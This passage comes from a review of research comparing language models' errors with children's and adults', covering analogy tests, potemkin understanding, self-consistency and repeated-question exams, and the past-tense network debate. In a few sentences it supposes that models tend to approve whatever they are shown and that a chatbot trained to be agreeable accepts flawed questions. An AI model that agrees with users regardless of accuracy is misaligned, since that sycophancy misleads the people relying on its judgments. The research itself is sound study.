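There is also some evidence that models represent relations internally. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) used analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to George Orwell". They left out any that a model could complete without the first pair or without "Jane Austen". They then copied the model's vector for "Jane Austen" into another prompt designed to make the model name the relation, and checked whether it produced "author of". The models named the right relation much more often for analogies they had solved than for those they had failed. So when these models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, solved an analogy, they did more than associate words. But they often failed to apply a relation even when it was present, whereas people usually find a relation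 easy to apply once they have identified it.

### Did they choose the same wrong answers?

A model that solved analogies as children do should also tend to choose the same wrong options. In the 2023 version, GPT-3 chose the children's most common wrong option in 39% of its errors and XLM-V in 33%, modestly above the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four wrong options. After "Pencil is to pencil case as sweater is to", children and both models tended to choose "pants" instead of the correct "closet". After "Stem is to plant as snout is to", children and GPT-3 chose "paws", but XLM-V correctly chose "mouse". Stevenson and colleagues concluded that the models tended to solve analogies by association "like children do".

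The 2025 version, which covered more models, reached a different conclusion. Johnson and colleagues measured how often each model, when it failed an analogy, chose the same wrong option as most children, corrected for chance. No model's errors were much like the children's. The models' errors were more like each other's, especially when the models had similar designs. Gemini and GPT-4o also made errors somewhat like those of adults, while Claude did not. But only about four adults answered each question, so their most common wrong answer is uncertain.

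The first of the five levels of match therefore holds for the weaker models and 12-year-olds, who had similar scores. The second holds only loosely, because every wrong option was an associate of the third word, so any error would have looked associative. The models and children mostly did not match in which associate they chose.

The evidence on the third level, failing the same items, is indirect. Children and all the models except Claude did worse when a wrong option was closer in meaning to the third word than the right answer was, or when the two pairs of words came from distant topics. But children also did worse on causal relations, such as heating and hot, than on relations such as part and whole, and most models did not. The study can't settle the fourth level, because the children never answered the altered questions, or the fifth, because Johnson and colleagues tested only behaviour.

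### Was the comparison fair?

The models answered every analogy they could process, while the game chose questions that each child had about a 65% to 85% chance of getting right. The wrong answers to hard analogies therefore came mostly from strong players, and those to easy ones from weaker players. Combining all ages could also hide a resemblance to the youngest children, who are most likely to answer by association. A model that made the same errors as a seven-year-old might agree poorly with a group whose average age was almost eleven.

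A model's errors also depend on how it gives its answer. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested models on 3,202 four-option school questions, using data on how many students had chosen each option. When the models saw all the options and chose a letter, 49% to 59% of their errors matched the students' most common wrong answer. When the researchers instead scored the probability of each answer's text separately, 39% to 44% matched, not far above the 33% expected by chance. RobBERT and XLM-V answered the Dutch analogies by a method like the second one, which could explain some of the difference between their errors and those of the other models, and perhaps those of the children.

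The children and the models also differed in prior exposure. Each child had some practice from solving at least 20 questions in the game, while the models may have seen the test questions in training. Stevenson and colleagues excluded GPT-4 because it solved more than 70% of the analogies from the third word alone. They suspected that the questions had entered its training data through their tests of earlier OpenAI models.

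Even the best models in the Dutch study are now old. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) gives an idea of how much models have improved since. Each of its puzzles gives three clues to different senses of one Dutch word. For instance, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer all lead to "advocaat". GPT-4o solved 56.3% of the puzzles, about as many as adult native speakers, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.8% at its highest reasoning setting. A current model would probably make too few errors on the children's analogies to allow much comparison.

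The puzzles also suggest a better way to sort errors, by how many of the clues an answer fits. An answer that fits only one clue is a bit like "egg", which goes with "chicken" but doesn't match the relation between "horse" and "stable".

| Wrong answers | Fietje 2, a small Dutch model | GPT-5.6 Sol | One adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits only one clue | 90 | 3 | 15 |
| Fits two clues | 35 | 13 | 16 |
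| No answer | 1 | 7 | 47 |
| Other | 62 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 188 | 28 | 79 |

Fietje usually failed to combine the clues at all, while most of Sol's errors were near misses. The adult mostly left the line blank, which the Dutch children's game and most multiple-choice tests would have recorded as choosing a wrong option. Nobody has given these puzzles to children, and the clues about football coaches would make them a poor test for seven-year-olds.

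### Other comparisons with children

Children's and models' errors also differ on analogies made of letters. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave such puzzles to 42 Dutch children aged seven to nine and to four models. If "a b" changes to "a c c", what should "g h" change to? Most people answer "g i i", moving the second letter forward by one and doubling it. The models sometimes copied the letters themselves and answered "g c c". Such answers made up 5% to 21% of each model's responses and none of the children's. "G c c" is defensible, but it shows that the models and the children differed in what they treated as the same change. Yet GPT-4o's overall score (65%) was nearly the same as the children's (66%).

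The closest later comparison for word meaning is *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), which includes 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. In its vocabulary task, children match a word to one of four pictures. Models that accept images, including GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, did the same task, answering each question at least ten times. Words that were hard for children tended to be hard for the models too, but the correlations were mostly small.

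Tan and colleagues also compared how often children and models chose each picture. When the task was to match a whole sentence to a picture, small models' choices were closer to those of less able children, and large models' choices were closer to those of more able children. For single words, how closely a model's choices resembled the children's depended on the particular model and changed little with the children's ability.

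These comparisons mix up accuracy with the choice of wrong answer. If d is the share of children who choose a picture and m is the model's share, the difference between them is the sum over all four pictures of

d × ln(d / m)

A score of zero means the model and the children made identical choices. Tan and colleagues added 10⁻¹² to each share to avoid dividing by zero. If 90% of children choose the right picture and the other 10% all choose the same wrong one, a model that is always right scores 2.44 because it never makes the children's error. A model that guesses at random scores 1.06, so it counts as more childlike, although it has no preference for the picture that misled the children.

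## Models that can define a concept and then misapply it

On the Dutch analogies, a model could score like a 12-year-old and still choose different wrong answers. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argue that such differences matter well beyond analogies, because developers often test models with exams written for people.

An exam covers only a tiny part of its subject. It works for people because they misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. A model that misunderstood haikus in a way people never do might pass the same exam. Mancoridis and colleagues call this false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin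 villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

### The argument in symbols

Let X be the set of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function

f: X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to the strings a learner accepts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people can have, and M the set that models can have.

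A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which the following holds:

if f is in H, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In words, a person who judges every string in S correctly must have the concept right. "Minimal" means that this would no longer hold if any string were left out. A model has potemkin understanding if it judges every string in S correctly but f ≠ f\*. Each string such a model gets wrong is a potemkin.

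For example, suppose "uncle" means a parent's brother, ignoring uncles by marriage, and people misread the word in only three ways. In this invented table, 1 means "an uncle" and 0 means "not an uncle".

| Reading of "uncle" | your mother's brother | your father's friend | your mother's brother Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: a parent's brother | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ann: any man of your parents' age | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 1 |
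| Ben: only your father's brothers | 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0 (wrong) |
| Cal: your father's brothers and friends | 0 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |
| Model: a parent's brother, unless the text names him | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) |

"Your mother's brother" and "your father's friend" form a keystone set. Ann, Ben and Cal each get at least one of them wrong, so a person who gets both right must have the correct reading. Neither is enough alone, because Ann gets the mother's brother right and Ben gets the father's friend right. The model gets both right despite its odd reading but then gets "your mother's brother Tom" wrong, which makes that case a potemkin.

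Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone sets are valid tests for models if M = H. The weaker condition that every misreading in M is also in H is enough, but the model in the table does not meet it.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares the rules that people and three models gave for puzzles made of coloured grids. Some rules produced the right answer but weren't the ones the puzzles' designers intended. People's unintended rules were still largely about objects, whereas the models' unintended rules mentioned objects much less than the rules they gave that matched the designers' intent. So the models' shortcuts probably differed from people's.

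### Seven models and 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins in seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques (such as the haiku), nine ideas from game theory (such as the zero-sum game) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They treated a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is.

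The models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers looked at how well it did on three tasks:

- Classifying: is this an example of the concept?
- Generating: write an example that meets certain conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity".
- Editing: change or complete a text so that it becomes an example, or stops being one.

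The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked whether these words rhyme, it answered that they don't.

The figure for classifying looks worse than it is. Since a model that guessed would be wrong half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate, so that 1 stands for guessing. The models therefore misclassified about 27% of the examples. The other two figures are plain failure rates and shouldn't be halved. (The published version gives 0.44 as the overall rate for classifying, apparently by mistake, since its own figures for the seven models average 0.55.)

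The overall rates also hide large differences between subjects. These are plain error rates, averaged over the seven models:

| Concepts | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were worst at recognising psychological biases but best at writing examples of them. The recognition task used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The answer key was the majority vote of three psychologists, who may have disagreed on some posts. When a model writes its own example, it can choose a clear one.

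Game theory shows the opposite pattern, probably because the generation prompts added extra conditions. One prompt asked for a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. (An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse.) Someone who understands the concept could fail this task by miscounting. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edited answers, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects results in that subject.

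### Do people pass the keystone and fail the task?

When a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it, the failure is a potemkin only if no person who gave that definition would fail in the same way. But students often memorise definitions that they can't apply. If a correct definition isn't a keystone, meaning an answer that shows a person understands the concept, then the experiment shows that definitions are a weak test for both people and models. It gives little evidence about whether models misunderstand concepts in nonhuman ways.

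Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They concede that one might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until the student has used it a few times. They therefore ran a simulation in which they added correct classifications to the keystone and counted how often a model then got ten further examples right. The rate rose from 0.19 with a definition alone to 0.40 with a definition and four correct classifications, an improvement they call modest.

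Ten correct answers in a row is a high standard, though. A learner who answers correctly 91% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, will get ten in a row right in only about 40% of attempts. So even given their results on the longer test, the models may have been doing fairly well on individual examples.

The researchers didn't give the tasks to people either. They reply that someone who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, and some of their examples are convincing. GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then failed to give a possible length for the third side of a triangle whose other sides are 7 and 2. However, the researchers picked these examples to illustrate their point. Without a human baseline, we can't tell how often people who can define "Pareto optimality" or "slant rhyme" misapply it.

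People's performance is easy to overestimate. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that models are worse than people at understanding simple statements, and concludes that the original comparison overestimated the people and underestimated the models.

People can also disagree about what counts as a right answer. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), five people judged model-generated counterexamples to definitions. On average they accepted 32%, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same set. But the people also disagreed with one another, and chance-corrected agreement between pairs was only 0.10 to 0.38. The keystone argument depends on there being a single correct interpretation, which is a reasonable assumption for "zero-sum game" but doubtful for a word like "close", since people may differ on whether two miles is close.

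Applying a concept may also require skills that defining it doesn't. To complete a haiku, a model has to count syllables, but a text-only model has little direct access to sound. Some of the failures with haikus and rhymes could therefore be failures of performance, like the errors small models made when Hu and Frank used harder test methods. This explanation doesn't fit the poem with "soft" very well, because GPT-4o could detect afterwards that the words don't rhyme. It may have had information about the sounds but not used it while writing.

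### Models that reject their own examples

A model might have an odd but stable idea of a concept, like the reading of "uncle" that excludes Tom, or it might apply one idea when it writes and another when it judges. To distinguish these possibilities, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own answer and asked whether that answer was an example of the concept. For example, a model would contradict itself if it offered "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (a pair of words with similar but not identical sounds) and then said they were not one.

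This test needs no answer key, and a model can't pass by always saying yes, because half the answers are supposed to be non-examples. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, which the paper doubles and reports as a score of 0.22. The score was 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, and 0.64 for GPT-4o. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgments of its own examples were no better than guessing.

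In a second automated test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded their own answers. They also graded versions in which they had deliberately made a small mistake. One Claude model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly called them third cousins, then marked its answer wrong. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time (a doubled error rate of 0.62).

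Mancoridis and colleagues describe 0.62 as a lower bound on the rate of potemkins, because a model that gives a wrong answer and then approves it doesn't count as failing. They reason that a model that rejects its own answer must have misunderstood the concept, either when answering or when grading. The figure is a lower bound only if these rejections rarely have other causes, such as the model making an arithmetic slip, writing an ambiguous question or failing to insert the mistake it was told to insert.

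The two tests also rank the models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o contradicted themselves most in the first test but had two of the three lowest error rates in the second. Gemini 2.0 had a low self-contradiction score in the first, 0.09, but the highest error rate in the second, 0.86. So the tests can't both be good measures of a single quantity called understanding.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, repeated this kind of test on ten models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They corrected agreement for chance, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, the models scored 0.89 when they judged their own valid examples and 0.67 when they judged their own invalid ones. Without the correction, they agreed with themselves in about 94% and 84% of cases. Mistral Large scored −0.44 on its invalid examples,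 so it contradicted itself on 72% of them.

The average of 0.89 and 0.67 is 0.78, which corresponds to 0.22 on the 2025 scale, the same score as the older models. This suggests that the problem didn't disappear with the models of 2024, though it doesn't prove that there was no progress, because the concepts and prompts were different.

A model can be consistent with itself and still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig also used a collection of medical errors that doctors had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these errors, even after adjusting for scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept didn't predict errors on that concept. The link therefore depends on differences among only ten models. A tendency to approve whatever they are shown could explain some of it, since it would lead models both to agree with many of their own answers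 and to accept mistakes.

### Applying a definition in 2026

Every model in the original experiment is now well behind the best current models. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested newer models for self-consistency but didn't repeat the tasks with human answer keys. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, come closer to testing whether current models can apply a definition. They used 1,244 questions that give a familiar word a new meaning and then require the model to use that meaning.

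| Model | Followed the new meaning |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.0% |

When Wu and Xiao removed the definitions, the two OpenAI models went back to the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so the definitions had changed their answers. This is good evidence that the strongest models can apply a simple definition they have just been given. It is weaker evidence about haikus and Nash equilibria, where the model has to rely on a definition it learned in training and often needs other skills too.

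*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar gap in tests where models first say what a story character knows, then use that to predict or judge what the character does. On one test, a Llama model was right about the character's knowledge 99.4% of the time but applied it correctly only 27.5% of the time. The gap was much smaller on a second test, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at part of the applied task than at the explicit one. Worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen's score on one kind of applied question from 38.0% to 66.5%. As with the Moroccan expressions, the models evidently had some ability that they didn't show when asked the plain question.

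Models can also be better at judging how a term is used than at judging its definition. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models can tell when someone uses a technical term in the wrong context, but can't reliably judge definitions of the term. They sometimes reject correct definitions and overlook missing parts of incomplete ones. Writing a good definition and recognising one are evidently different abilities, and the original experiment tested only writing.

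*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found a related contrast in 21 models tested on abstract words such as "justice". The models' ratings of how closely a word is tied to things like the senses or social life were fairly close to people's. But when the models listed a word's properties freely, they relied too much on word associations and mentioned emotions and inner states too rarely. The correlation with people's lists never exceeded 0.38, compared with more than 0.9 between groups of people. A model can therefore have information about a word but rarely use it unless asked.

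### Right once or right every time

In any of these tests, a single wrong answer could be a slip. *Humanity's First Exam*, from Google, separates slips from lasting failures by asking easy questions repeatedly and in slightly different forms. Its 544 questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the same logic. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

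The main measure of consistency is the probability that a model gets four out of four tries right on all four questions in a family. If a model was right on c of its six tries at a question, the probability that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is 1 if all six tries were right, 1/3 if five were, and 1/15 if four were. The family's score is the product for its four questions. A model with one wrong answer in 24 tries is right 96% of the time, but its score for that family is only 1/3.

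The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right and averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 tries at a question to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, led with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter measure. Some decline is inevitable, as it was with the strict scores for idioms, because one mistake is enough to fail a question. But if the top models' mistakes had been scattered at random, their strict scores would have averaged only about 60%, so their mistakes cluster on particular questions.

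A consistency test shows that clustering, which a single score does not. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Only the first half looks like a lasting failure. Among the 12 best models, most families with any mistakes had them on just one of the four questions, and different models often failed the same one. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question and had little trouble with the other three.

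A potemkin, in which a model seems to understand a concept but doesn't, would produce a similar pattern of errors. A model that refused to call a named man an uncle would answer most questions about uncles correctly but fail every time it had to identify Tom as one. But a picture in which one object partly hides another would produce the same pattern even if the model understood every concept involved.

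An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers on this exam to errors of perception, most often a misjudged position or direction, or a miscount of objects. A second judge attributed 72% to perception. The nine best models had consistency scores of 83% to 97% on text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% on families with images. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. The exam is therefore mainly evidence about perception. Only 18 of the 136 families are about reasoning and language, too few for a precise estimate.

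About 8% of wrong answers involved errors closer to word meaning, in which the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question whose details had changed. Wu and Xiao found a similar pattern in passages that used special vocabulary without defining it. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of questions wrong when the special term was a familiar word with a new meaning, but 25% when it was an invented word. Children also had more trouble with the sharp metal "rope" than with the "gler".

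Such errors can be consistent. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of Wu and Xiao's 761 questions about special vocabulary wrong on its first try. On 93 of these, it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further tries, so asking again would not have revealed the mistake.

It is unclear how consistent people would be, because no one answered the variants or took the Google exam twice. Four people answered each original question once, and the researchers kept only the questions that at least three of them got right. Even on those questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' accuracy on single tries. *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026) retested people on reasoning problems and found that the distance between sets of answers was about 11.5 for two different people and 9.0 for one person's first and second attempts. People have stable habits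 of reasoning, but their answers also vary a lot between attempts.

The exam also gives some evidence that models fail differently from people. Across 19 categories of question, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but not for models. But the researchers had kept only questions that at least one model failed, so the exam may exaggerate the difference.

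### Children usually use a word before they can define it

Young children mostly show the opposite pattern, using words they can't define. A two-year-old can ask for a spoon without being able to say what a spoon is. Similarly, three-year-olds could find "the tower with the hat", although young children are poor at explaining metaphors. A good definition from such a child would be strong evidence of understanding, which may be why definitions seem a natural keystone.

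A child's correct use of a word can be misleading evidence of understanding, just as a model's correct definition can. The five-year-olds who accepted an unrelated old man as a "grandpa" could presumably use the word correctly for their own grandfathers, so a test limited to familiar grandfathers would have missed their mistake.

In school, pupils often learn a term's definition before they have any use for it, which reverses the usual order. A teenager who imagines the greenhouse effect as a glass-like shell around the Earth might still correctly recite that certain gases trap heat. Because people actually make this mistake, a teacher can learn to expect it and include a question that exposes it. On the keystone argument, the problem with models is that teachers have no such experience of their mistakes.

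Models' training data also contains many definitions, so it isn't surprising that models can produce them. For ordinary words, the data contains far more examples of use than definitions, and the gap between defining and using them may be small or absent. GPT-4o, for example, was about as good at using a word sense in new sentences as at defining it. The gap could be widest for terms that people define more often than they use, such as "accismus", the pretended refusal of something one wants. If so, schoolchildren should show the same gap for words they have seen only in textbooks.

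## Whether a shared error means a shared representation

If schoolchildren and a language model could both define "accismus" but kept misapplying it, they might still represent the word differently. Both may have encountered the definition more often than examples, which could cause the same error in learners that otherwise have little in common.

Here, two learners share a representation if their internal states organise a meaning in similar ways. For example, both might link a film and its disc so closely that one word can stand for either. This kind of match belongs to the fifth and hardest level, and errors are only indirect evidence of it.

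### How much an error can prove

A shared error supports a shared representation only to the extent that the error would be less likely without one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

odds after = odds before × P(error | shared) / P(error | not shared)

P(error | shared) is the probability that both learners would make the error if they shared a representation, and P(error | not shared) is the probability that both would make it if they didn't. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of a shared representation unchanged.

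In this invented example, a researcher begins by putting the chance of a shared representation at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4.

| Error that children and a model both make | Probability if shared | Probability if not shared | Ratio | Chance of a shared representation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more frequent sense of a word | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Accepting a "round movie" but avoiding the phrase in their own speech or writing | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 67% |
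| The same, if chatbots tend to agree with users | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 25% |

Almost any learner that has met one sense of a word much more often than the other will favor that sense, so the error in the top row is next to no evidence of a shared representation. Accepting the phrase "round movie" is a more distinctive error, because nobody calls movies round and so frequency can't explain it. But a learner that was merely confused about movies might use the phrase too.

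The last row shows how easily that advantage can disappear. A chatbot trained to be agreeable might accept a clumsy question about a round movie, and it would avoid using the phrase itself because the phrase is rare in its training text. It would then behave like the children for reasons unrelated to films and discs.

So the result depends heavily on how often learners with a different representation make the same error, which is also the hardest number to estimate. One way is to build such a learner and test it. Rabagliati and colleagues did something like this when they compared children's choices with those of a program that used only word associations and the frequency of each sense.

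Collecting more errors of the same kind doesn't help much, because a learner that follows frequency on one word will probably follow it on others. If a model and a group of children chose the frequent sense of ten different words, the ten errors would be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. It would therefore be a mistake for the researcher to raise the ratio from the top row to the tenth power and conclude that there is a 45% chance of a shared representation.

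The absence of an error is also evidence. If the model rejected round movies, the chance in the second row would fall from 20% to about 14%.

### The network that produced "goed"

Psychologists and linguists argued about this inference long before chatbots existed, using children's past-tense errors. Many children learning English first say "came" and "went", then also "comed" and "goed", and finally settle on the right forms, so a graph of their accuracy with irregular verbs is roughly U-shaped. These errors concern a word's form, not its meaning, but they raised the same question of whether a network that makes a child's mistakes works like a child.

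The usual explanation of "goed" was that the child had discovered the rule "add -ed" and applied it too widely. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland described a network that made the same errors without containing any rule. They compared the network to a honeycomb. A honeycomb's regular pattern comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, and no part of the honeycomb contains a description of the pattern.

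The network had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, with every input connected to every output. If an output unit was off when it should have been on, the training procedure slightly strengthened its connections from the active inputs. If it was on when it should have been off, the procedure weakened them. All the verbs shared these connections, so learning "walked" could interfere with "went".

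Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes through the list. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it for another 190 passes. They assessed the network's errors by comparing the strength of candidate past tenses, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". The correct forms of the common irregular verbs were strongest at first. The "-ed" forms were stronger from about the 11th to the 30th pass, and then the correct forms recovered.

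In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince pointed out that the decline began exactly when the new verbs raised the share of regular verbs in the training list from 20% to 80%. They argued that the network could have produced almost any curve if it had been given a different list.

Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that their schedule exaggerated the change. They assumed that children can learn the past tense only of verbs they already know in the present, and that a child's vocabulary grows in a burst that brings in many regular verbs. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of four children's speech. Regular verbs always made up about half of the children's verbs, and their share didn't consistently rise before errors like "goed" began. The network therefore matched the children's curve with the help of a change the children hadn't experienced.

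Pinker and Prince suggested another reason for the early correct forms, which is that children first memorise them as separate words. A boy called Adam said "fell-down" ten times in one sample without ever saying "fall". A child who hasn't yet connected the two words has no reason to turn "fall" into "falled".

A U-shaped curve can appear without a sudden change in the training list. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, trained small networks to reproduce a wave in which one stretch had been shifted upwards by 0.8. The shifted stretch stood in for the irregular verbs, and the mix of examples stayed the same throughout. The shift the networks learned first reached about 0.65, then fell to 0.43 as they got better at the rest of the wave, and finally approached 0.8.

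This weakens Pinker and Prince's objection in principle, but perhaps not for real children. The setback was large when exceptions made up 2.5% of the examples and almost vanished at 40%, and about half of the children's verbs were irregular. The result also depends on what the network is learning, since one of the four waves that Sabatelli tried produced practically no setback. All the exceptions in a wave shared a single shift, whereas irregular forms such as "went" and "gave" have little in common.

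### An error that every theory predicts

Children and the 1986 network also shared a less famous error. Both tended to leave verbs ending in "t" or "d" unchanged in the past tense, as English does with "hit" and "cut". Rumelhart and McClelland hadn't designed the network to do this, so the shared error looked like strong support for their model.

Pinker and Prince listed several possible causes of the error. Children might hear the final "t" in "hit" and think the verb is already in the past tense. That can't be true of the network, which always received correct pairs of present and past forms. Its experience with regular past tenses, which also end in "t" or "d", might have carried over to "hit". Either learner might have noticed that unchanging verbs all end in one of these sounds. Or children might add the ending and then drop it to avoid an awkward cluster of sounds.

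We can't distinguish these causes using English verbs, because the verbs that don't change in the past tense end in the same sounds as regular past-tense forms. The shared error is about equally likely under all the theories, so it favours none of them.

Plurals offer a better test. Nouns that don't change in the plural, such as "sheep", generally don't end in an "s" sound. So if children still avoided adding an ending to "lens", they would be reacting to the similarity between the end of the word and the plural ending, not to a pattern among unchanging nouns.

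### Checking the errors one verb at a time

Later networks had far fewer problems with real verbs. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, showed that a newer design that reads and writes words one sound at a time could learn nearly all regular and irregular past tenses. They argued that this answered most of the objections from 1988, and that the network's errors were often humanlike.

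Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, tested that last claim with 20 copies of the network. Each copy learned from one of two overlapping lists of verbs, and the copies otherwise differed only in their random starting values. The test used invented verbs such as "scride", for which people had already supplied past tenses. Some people had said "scrided", and other possibilities were "scrode" and "scrid". All the copies did almost perfectly on the real verbs in their training lists, but on the invented ones, the correlation between a copy's preferences and people's ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones.

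People differ from one another too, so Corkery and colleagues also treated 50 copies of the network as 50 participants and combined their answers. The correlation with people's answers was 0.45 for regular forms and 0.19 for irregular ones. The combined networks preferred an irregular form for four verbs where people nearly always chose the regular one. The one verb that people most often treated as irregular was "chind", which they usually left unchanged, while the networks favoured "chound". An older program that used explicit rules, each with a confidence score, fitted the human data best on six of eight measures.

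Stopping the training early made the networks resemble people more on invented verbs. After 10 passes through the training list, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.50. But at that stage the networks got only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs right, far fewer than an English speaker would.

Looking back on the argument after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that it was unclear which side had won, although the network's central ideas had spread widely through the study of language. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, a 2023 reply, is more critical of networks and describes forty years in which they failed to reproduce children's patterns of "-ed" errors. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) found that networks can also err in the opposite direction from people, in this case on a Spanish verb pattern that has no basis in sound or meaning.

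Both theories can explain "goed" by itself, so the more useful tests are those for which they predict different results. McClelland and Patterson describe several in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. If children acquire a rule, they should start using the regular ending suddenly and apply it to all kinds of verbs. If they strengthen connections, the change should be gradual, and a verb's sound and meaning should affect whether they use the ending.

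### Paintings, cities and stew

The best recent case for shared mechanisms comes from everyday reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios and asked them to choose between two words to fill a gap. In one scenario, Chicago is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Turning around doesn't change what is north of Ali, whether it is Chicago or a nearby painting. But people were right more often about distant places (64%) than about nearby things such as paintings (58%), and the models generally did better on distant places too.

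People got 71% of the answers right overall. The model that matched them best, a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, got 61%. Across 22 combinations of scenario type and question format, the strength of the model's preference for the right answer correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89.

Changing one noun could greatly change how people answered. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee gets colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% said the stew gets colder. The model's answers also changed with the noun, although their correlation with people's answers on scenarios like these was only 0.40. Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors, because a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a question again, and some defended their answers.

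Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the attention heads responsible. Some heads were most sensitive to changes in the relation, as from "north of" to "south of". Others were more sensitive to changes that should make no difference, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. When the researchers disabled these content-sensitive heads, the model's answers became much less like people's. Disabling the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than disabling heads at random. The same pattern held across the 15 models they examined this way.

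They conclude that models make humanlike errors because they match patterns, and that people also rely heavily on pattern matching. Disabling the model's content-sensitive heads reduced its resemblance to people, which is stronger evidence than a similar score because it links the resemblance to particular parts of the model. But the study had no comparable intervention on people, so the conclusion about them still rests on behaviour. Disabling the heads also lowered the model's accuracy, and some of the lost resemblance may just reflect that damage.

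The answers about the stew may also have a simpler explanation. Writers seldom mention a stove for no reason, so when Ali turns one on, readers will assume that this affects the stew. "Colder" is the right answer only for someone who treats the text as a logic puzzle. People and models could both be following this storytelling convention, which models learn from text that people write.

### When the input or the test is to blame

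That convention would be a common cause, something that leads two learners to the same error without giving them similar representations. The most obvious candidate is similar input. Children and models both learn from what people say and write, and encounter some senses of a word more often than others.

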